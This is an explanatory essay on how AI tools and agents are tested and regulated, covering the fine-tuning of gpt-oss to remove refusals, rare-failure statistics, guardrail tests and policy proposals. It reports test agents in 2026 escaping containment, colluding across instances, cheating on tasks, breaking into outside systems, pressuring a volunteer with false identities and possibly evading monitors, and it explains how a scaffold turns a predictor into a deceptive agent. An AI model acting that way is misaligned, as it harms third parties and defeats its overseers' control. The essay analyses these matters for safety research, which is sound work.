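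A fixed set of questions can test for dangerous abilities too, but a low score may mislead. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested gpt-oss, a language model OpenAI was about to release. On one set of questions about creating a biological threat, it scored zero because it refused to answer. After they trained it to stop refusing and to use a web browser better, it scored above their estimate for human experts.

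Elicitation is meant to keep testers from wrongly concluding that a tool is safe. Testers who bring out a dangerous ability have shown that it exists, but if they fail, the ability may be absent or they may not have tried hard enough.

| What the developer has to show | What the test needs | What the test can create |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is accurate | Held-out data | Nothing more capable than the tool |
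| It lacks dangerous abilities | Fixed questions, varied prompts and added software | An agent, if testers let the tool act through other software |
| Others can't easily add those abilities | Further training towards them | A more dangerous version of the tool |

How much elicitation a tool needs depends on what outsiders can do with it. If a company keeps the weights and only sells answers, a customer can build a scaffold around the tool but can't retrain it without stealing a copy or getting the company's help. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and, with enough computing power, retrain it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore recommends testing such models for the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify them.

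### Training a model towards harm

Wallace and colleagues wanted to know the most harm a capable attacker could do with gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss as this attacker would, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

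The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained one version to do better on biology tasks using a web browser, and another to solve computer security puzzles by running commands in a closed environment. Even this test depended partly on held-out data, because they measured the results with puzzles and questions they had kept out of training.

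The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It still scored below o3, one of OpenAI's existing models, on every internal biology test except one, where it was a single point ahead. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" threshold, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The security training made little difference, and none of the models could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss. It did not release the retrained versions.

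A determined attacker might do better than the study suggests. Wallace and colleagues had limited training data and used simple scaffolds, and they did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training set. They also did not give the rival open-weight models the same treatment, so their comparison underestimates what an attacker could do with those models.

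This is the clearest case of a test that can create the hazard it measures. The retrained versions were weaker than a model OpenAI already had, so they added little danger, but OpenAI had to make them to find that out. If the training had pushed gpt-oss past the threshold, OpenAI would have had a model that was hazardous by OpenAI's own definition.

The testers made a more dangerous version of a model that already existed. A test like this could therefore show at most that releasing a tool responsibly requires first building something dangerous, not that building the tool does. OpenAI had also already trained gpt-oss extensively by reinforcement learning and taught it to browse the web, so it was hardly a pure tool.

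The same test on a narrow tool would create a different hazard. If testers retrained Evo 2 on the viral genomes its developers had left out, they might get a predictor more useful to someone making a weapon, but it still could not act. Developers could reduce this danger by also leaving out a group of harmless genomes and measuring how quickly retraining on those genomes made up for the gap, much as Lee and colleagues used Korean to study how well a model forgets. The result would only be indirect evidence, since dangerous knowledge might be easier to restore than harmless knowledge.

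### Three hundred thousand trials

Testers also need to know how often a tool fails, and rare failures take a very large number of trials to rule out. If a tool fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, a tester who sees no failures needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

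n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Bounding the failure rate at 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 474,000 in total. The trials also have to resemble the tool's real use, and 300,000 variations on the same few questions would be much weaker evidence than 300,000 independent trials.

A person who spent two minutes on each answer would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, to check 300,000 answers. Even 300,000 checks might not be enough for a popular product. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. At 1 failure in 100,000, each billion queries would produce 10,000 failures. This is why developers increasingly use AI systems as testers.

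Scientific tools have a different problem, a shortage of measurements to check against, and AI testers can't make up for it. Even if DeepMind had kept all of the roughly 100,000 known protein structures for testing AlphaFold 2 and found no serious errors, it could only have put an upper limit of about 3 in 100,000 on the rate of such errors.

For language models, checking is usually the bottleneck. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI now automates it. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last answer and had a new model write a replacement. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then checked the new answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

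OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of how often each kind of behaviour would occur after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. On the paper's main statistical test, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they did better where a rate had changed a lot. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

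Jones and colleagues tried to use small samples of requests to forecast rare failures among many more. They had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write thousands of requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, then estimated the probability p that each request would get a harmful answer. Each time the number of requests grows tenfold, −ln p for the riskiest one shrinks by a roughly constant factor. If the riskiest of 100 requests succeeds 0.1% of the time and the riskiest of 1,000 succeeds 1% of the time, the method would predict about 5% for the riskiest of 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest of 100,000. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth.

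Neither method needs an agent as the tester. A model that reads and labels answers is a tool, and so is one that writes questions for a program to send. The version of Claude that wrote the dangerous requests is more worrying, because it would also comply with requests from anyone who stole it.

### Fixed tests and testers that adapt

A fixed test uses the same questions for every model, so developers can compare the results. But they may train towards it, and it may not cover the situations where a model fails. Models can also recognise many fixed tests. GPT-5.2 classified conventional tests as tests almost every time, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones that OpenAI built from them. If a model behaved well only in conversations it classified as tests, its results on conventional tests would overstate how well it behaves in real use.

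An adaptive tester uses each answer to choose the next question, as binary search does. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, built one for arithmetic problems whose names and numbers can vary. The failures clustered. In one problem about coloured golf balls, 82% of the failures of a small version of gpt-oss involved the fraction 2/7. A tester that detects such a pattern can choose more questions that the model is likely to get wrong.

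This would exaggerate the failure rate, so the program corrects for it. If P(z) is how often question z comes up in ordinary sampling and Q(z) is how often the tester asks it, each failure counts as P(z)/Q(z) of a failure. For example, if a particular fraction appears in 5% of ordinary questions but in half of the tester's, each failure on a question containing it counts as a tenth of a failure. In the best case, Kim and colleagues needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling for the same precision. But their method can't be used to locate failures until some have occurred, and they left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures.

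Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* by grading how bad each answer is instead of only counting failures. They studied models that produce absurdly long or repetitive answers. Their program keeps the prompts that led to the worst answers, makes small changes to them, and repeats the process with a stricter standard. If it keeps the worst tenth four times, and 30% of the final group count as failures, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁴ × 0.3, or 3 in 100,000. The method needed as few as 200 answers from a model.

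However, these rates apply to prompts the program generates, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use. The length of an answer is also easy to grade, whereas testers looking for dangerous abilities would need a measure of how close a harmless answer came to being harmful.

These two adaptive testers are sampling programs with no goals beyond the test, and neither is hazardous. A tester that has to invent a new kind of attack, or persuade a model over a long conversation, needs much more skill. Human experts can do this slowly, and a capable AI agent might do it faster. Developers of general-purpose models may therefore want agents as testers. AlphaFold 2 can't hold a conversation, so testing it doesn't require an agent that can persuade it.

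### Tools that judge agents

A guardrail like the one LawZero plans to build from Scientist AI has to recognise when an agent is about to do harm. Its developers therefore need examples of agents behaving badly, and plenty of examples of unusual but harmless behaviour to check for false alarms.

Recordings can supply many of these examples. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company ran its monitoring systems on records of what the agents had done. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke in. A new attack would be a harder test, because OpenAI had used what it learned from investigating this one to improve its monitoring.

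A recording also can't respond to the guardrail. When a guardrail blocks a real agent, the agent may try another route or split the action into smaller steps that look harmless. To test for this, developers need something that reacts, such as a person playing the agent's part or an agent whose actions have no real effects.

OpenAI used the second approach to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent inside the company. It started from 120,000 recorded sessions in which employees had used an earlier agent. OpenAI considered it potentially dangerous to connect the new agent to live systems, so it had another language model make up the systems' responses. A third model then tried to tell the simulated sessions from real ones. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one in only 11.6% of comparisons. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator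 could consult the project's files and records of earlier responses.

However, a guardrail could pass a simulated test and still overlook harm that depends on how a real system behaves. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer service agents with stand-ins for any software that could change an account. A hundred simulated sessions take less than ten minutes, but they don't test what the real software would do or what side effects would follow. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

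Recordings and simulations let developers test a guardrail without giving an agent real power, but somebody must have built an agent to produce the behaviour. The guardrail's developers don't have to build one themselves, because companies already sell capable agents, and the guardrail would be unnecessary if nobody had built dangerous ones. Preparing for agents more capable than any that exist is harder, because recordings of today's agents may not contain the tricks that later ones would use. Whoever builds the next agent could test the guardrail on it before giving it access to anything real, so the test wouldn't require building an extra agent.

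### Agents that reached real systems

In 2026, three organisations reported that agents they were testing had acted on real systems outside the tests. All three were measuring how well agents could carry out cyberattacks, and for these tests they had switched off safeguards that the public versions have.

The most serious case occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible. According to METR (2026), which investigated independently, roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate.

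Many of the agents were trying to cheat on tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI later found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of ordinary ChatGPT. The test conditions, which helped testers see the model's full abilities, also made the model much more dangerous to test.

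OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the connection open. One model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, although it criticises how far one model went to complete its task.

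The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access during a security exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a volunteer who maintained it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented worse outcomes.

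These incidents occurred in tests of agents. The testers had given each system the goal of breaking into something and let it run commands over many steps. A tool that takes a protein sequence and returns coordinates has no comparable way to reach another computer, and comparing its answers with held-out structures doesn't give it one. The incidents are therefore not evidence that testing such a tool is dangerous.

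The containment failures at OpenAI and AISI are relevant to a tool project as soon as its testers build an agent. If they put a general predictor in a scaffold and connect it to the internet to see what someone could achieve by misusing it, they face the same hazard, even though the planned product only answers questions. They would also have less experience of containing agents than those two organisations, which test agents every week.

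Testers can still choose how much danger a test involves. AISI now requires a justification for giving any test internet access, and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. A tool's developers could use only simulated systems and keep the test machines physically disconnected from any network, though they might then underestimate what an attacker with a live connection could do. If that leaves them too uncertain to publish the weights, they can keep the weights private and offer only the tool's answers.

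## What could be built if dangerous agents were barred?

A company can keep a tool's weights private, but its rivals may release theirs. Some researchers therefore want laws that would restrict dangerous agents or general-purpose systems while still allowing people to build tools. Such a law might also block useful tools, depending on which systems it restricts and whether toolmakers need them.

### Two places to draw the line

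Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for MIRI that the United States and China would lead. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. The treaty therefore limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, it bans training.
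- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve each training run, which may only use techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10²², nobody needs approval.
- For models that already exist, it bans further training above 10²³.

Anyone could own up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips without inspection. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at full speed, would perform 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years.

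Better training methods would gradually weaken these limits. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 243 times as many today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose systems. They would encourage research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, and allow exemptions from the computing limits for activities such as self-driving cars. Since a self-driving car is an agent, the treaty mainly separates narrow systems from general ones and small training runs from large ones, rather than agents from non-agents.

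Another plan from 2025 relies more on liability and directly accounts for autonomy. Its rules depend on whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, where intelligence means expert-level skill at its tasks. Developers of a system strong in all three would need approval before training it and would be liable for any harm it did, even if they had not been negligent. Developers of a system strong in two would have to register it before training and pass independent audits before release. The plan also caps training at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the treaty's limit.

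Under the liability plan, the computing used to train a teacher model counts towards its student's total. A small tool would therefore break the cap if its developer had distilled it from a model already at the limit. The total also includes computing used to prepare data, except where a person has since made a significant change. Read strictly, this would include the computing used by an AI agent to write the training code, unless people had substantially rewritten that code.

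The treaty is more lenient about existing teacher models, because people could keep running models trained before it took effect. Both plans assume that developers can make most of the tools people want with limited computing power, or with help from general models that stay within the limits.

### Four projects

A protein-structure model like AlphaFold 2 could clearly still be built. A rough calculation from its chips and training time gives fewer than 10²² operations, so it would not need approval under the treaty. Under the liability plan, it would count as intelligent but neither general nor autonomous. A weather model is similar, though a large enough training run would need inspectors. Both kinds of model can learn from measurements and earlier predictors, so they could still be trained without dangerous agents.

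Some narrow tools are larger. Training the largest version of the DNA model Evo 2 took more than twice as many operations as the treaty allows. The treaty would ban a similar project unless it received an exemption, even though Evo 2 did not learn from an agent. Evo 2 would fall well below the liability plan's cap, but the plan suggests stricter rules for an expert virology system, even a narrow one that takes no actions.

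A general scientific predictor, such as Scientist AI at the scale of today's leading models, would exceed the treaty's computing limit. Research into how to train it could also be illegal if it made general-purpose systems much more capable. Designing the predictor to have no goals would not change this. That is consistent with MIRI's earlier warning that a system trained far enough on medicine could acquire general reasoning and then goals.

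The fourth project is a drug-discovery programme in which software chooses a target, designs molecules, orders tests from an automated laboratory and plans the next round from the results. If nobody approves the individual steps, the software is an agent. The treaty would still allow the programme to use an existing general model as the planner, together with new narrow models. Under the liability plan, much would depend on whether the planner was narrow or general.

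| Project | Under the treaty | Under the liability plan | What the developers might lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure model | Could proceed | Could proceed | A better coding agent in future |
| Weather model | Could proceed, with inspectors above 10²² operations | Could proceed | A better coding agent in future |
| General scientific predictor | Barred at the scale of leading models | Registration and audits if it counts as passive; otherwise approval before training | Any teacher or engineer above the limits |
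| Automated drug discovery | Could proceed with existing general models and new narrow ones | Registration and audits with a narrow planner; approval before training with a general one | A more capable general agent to plan or engineer the work |

### Now that capable agents exist

When Armstrong and Gwern first raised the objection, nobody had built an agent that could do serious harm. Since then, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into other organisations' systems. A developer who has one of these agents do engineering work isn't creating a new agent. The question now is whether building the next tool requires a more dangerous agent than those that already exist.

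A ban on agents more dangerous than today's would leave tool-makers with all the help they need, unless some safe non-agentic tools can't be built without such agents. In that case, the objection that hazardous agents must come first would still apply, but only to those tools. Protein and weather models give no reason to expect that more dangerous agents will be needed. For general scientific predictors, there is no good evidence either way. A laboratory could gather some by no longer upgrading the agents it uses for engineering and seeing whether its tools kept improving.

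However, not everyone can use the existing agents. If building a tool required an agent as capable at engineering as the unreleased OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face attack, a team outside OpenAI might have to build another dangerous agent.

Existing agents also create a problem for the treaty. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive monitoring. In 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. That view is harder to defend now that Anthropic has told investors its research has met the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration. If governments restricted the use of existing agents too, tool-makers would lose the agents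 they already use for engineering.

Permitting tools could also make the outcome worse if the restriction on agents later failed, because an agent with excellent forecasting and planning tools would be more dangerous than one without them. A planning tool of roughly human ability might help a weak agent more than it helped people, who can already plan at that level. The case for permitting such tools therefore depends partly on how long the restriction would last.

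### Turning a predictor into an agent

Someone can turn a general predictor into an agent with a short scaffold. Suppose the predictor estimates Q(G | r, a), the probability of reaching a goal G, given a record r of events so far and a possible next action a. The scaffold repeats four steps:

1. Ask the predictor to list possible next actions.
2. Ask it for Q(G | r, a) for each action.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
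4. Add the action and its result to the record, then return to step 1.

Suppose the goal is to find a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme within a month. The predictor estimates a 6% chance of success if the company tests variants of last week's best molecule, 4% if it starts again with a different one, and 9% if it rents a second laboratory, so the scaffold rents the laboratory. If an accountant then questions the bill, and a misleading reply is more likely to help reach the goal than an honest one, the scaffold sends the misleading reply.

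Every estimate in this example could be honest, and nobody has to reward the predictor for results. Step 3, which is ordinary code, selects actions for their outcomes. Improving the predictor also improves the agent, without any change to the scaffold. If each step of a 20-step task independently has a 90% chance of going right, the agent completes the task about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 82%.

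A programmer can undo this by making step 3 display the best action, but anyone with unrestricted access to the predictor can change it back. The liability plan covers this case by counting a system as autonomous if people could easily make it carry out long tasks. A general predictor with public weights would probably count as autonomous, even if it had no goals of its own. AlphaFold 2 would not, because it can't list actions or estimate their chances of success.

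Keeping the weights private would help, because the scaffold has to query the predictor at every step. The company could look for long series of questions about what to do next and refuse to answer them. This would also block some legitimate users, and a determined person could spread the questions over several accounts.

### When the best plan is an agent

The user might build such a scaffold on the tool's own advice. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong imagines a user asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources the user controls. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else the user has. So for almost any goal, the best plan might be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and a more capable tool would make this plan better.

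This need not be explicit in the plan. It could be a side effect of a complicated proposal, or the plan could lead people to consult the tool so often and follow its advice so closely that they in effect carry out its decisions. Armstrong adds that a tool with the wrong preferences might hide this part of the plan.

Armstrong's argument applies only to a tool that can consider plans involving itself. A route planner compares only roads, so it can't recommend that its owner give it a bank account. One commenter suggested asking the tool to do a limited task and then stop, since a tool that obeyed would not create an agent that kept going. The reply was that a tool could suggest a plan that creates an agent and then stop. The exchange also included a concession that the argument clearly works in a toy example, but that working out how far it extends to real systems is a much longer project.

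Armstrong's main point holds even if the tool doesn't want anything. If an agent would achieve the goal more reliably, an honest predictor should report that when asked. An instruction to leave out plans that involve building an agent would deal with the obvious cases. But somebody would have to check what a plan would lead to in order to catch one that creates an agent as a side effect.

### Why customers might choose agents

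Another commenter asked how to stop people from making a tool more like an agent when each small step seems like a good idea. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern gives an economic reason why people would keep taking those steps. People usually want a result, not advice about how to get it. A driver uses a route planner to reach a destination, and would prefer to get there without driving. Gwern also cites YouTube, which switched from predicting the next video a person would watch to using reinforcement learning.

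People can slow a process down, as Amdahl's law describes, but they can also make its results worse. In advanced chess, a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the person mainly chose between moves that the program suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Today people contribute mostly by preparing openings.

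A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a program is wrong in a share e of cases. A reviewer catches a share c of its mistakes, but also wrongly overrules a share f of its correct answers. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the review helps only when

e × c > (1 − e) × f.

With e = 10%, c = 50% and f = 2%, the reviewer prevents 5 mistakes in every 100 cases and adds 1.8. If the program improves to e = 1%, the same reviewer prevents 0.5 and adds about 2. The review would be worthwhile only if the program's mistakes were at least four times as harmful as the reviewer's. This is plausible for a drug that might kill patients, but not for most chess moves.

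Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. A rule that applied to every competitor would remove most of the advantage of building agents when others don't. A rule in only one country would do less. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They also acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for the treaty they propose.

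Liability would change each company's incentives. Suppose an agent would earn a company $10 million a year more than a tool, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year, so a company that had to pay for it would choose the tool. But a company worth $2 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $2 million a year, and it would still choose the agent. The liability plan would therefore also make executives personally liable for gross negligence and let courts order dangerous work to stop. Under the plan, liability is a stopgap until governments can license powerful systems.

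In some fields, the law can require people to approve each important step. If a drug takes ten years to develop, including seven years of clinical trials that people must supervise, automating everything else can make the process at most 1.4 times as fast. Agents would then have only a limited advantage over tools, and every competitor would face the same delay. The requirement protects patients only if the reviewers have time to disagree. Gwern sees signs that pressure on American drone operators is turning human approval into a formality.

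### OpenAI's pause

In September 2026, OpenAI temporarily restricted its own agents after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools (other software that a model can operate). A month earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI had promised stronger safeguards after the Hugging Face attack and early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber abilities.

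OpenAI restricted tool use, which lets a scaffold turn a model's answers into actions. The pause did not cover less capable models or answering questions without other software. OpenAI also kept some agents running to test its defences, with teams of them trying to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account that the agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it found no easy way for the agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

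The agents' discoveries included a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Finding the flaw was useful security work, but the same skill could have been used to exploit it. OpenAI thus relied on capable agents to make it safer to train more of them. The published accounts don't show whether human experts could have found the same problems, or how long it would have taken them.

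OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October but barred internet access during training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.
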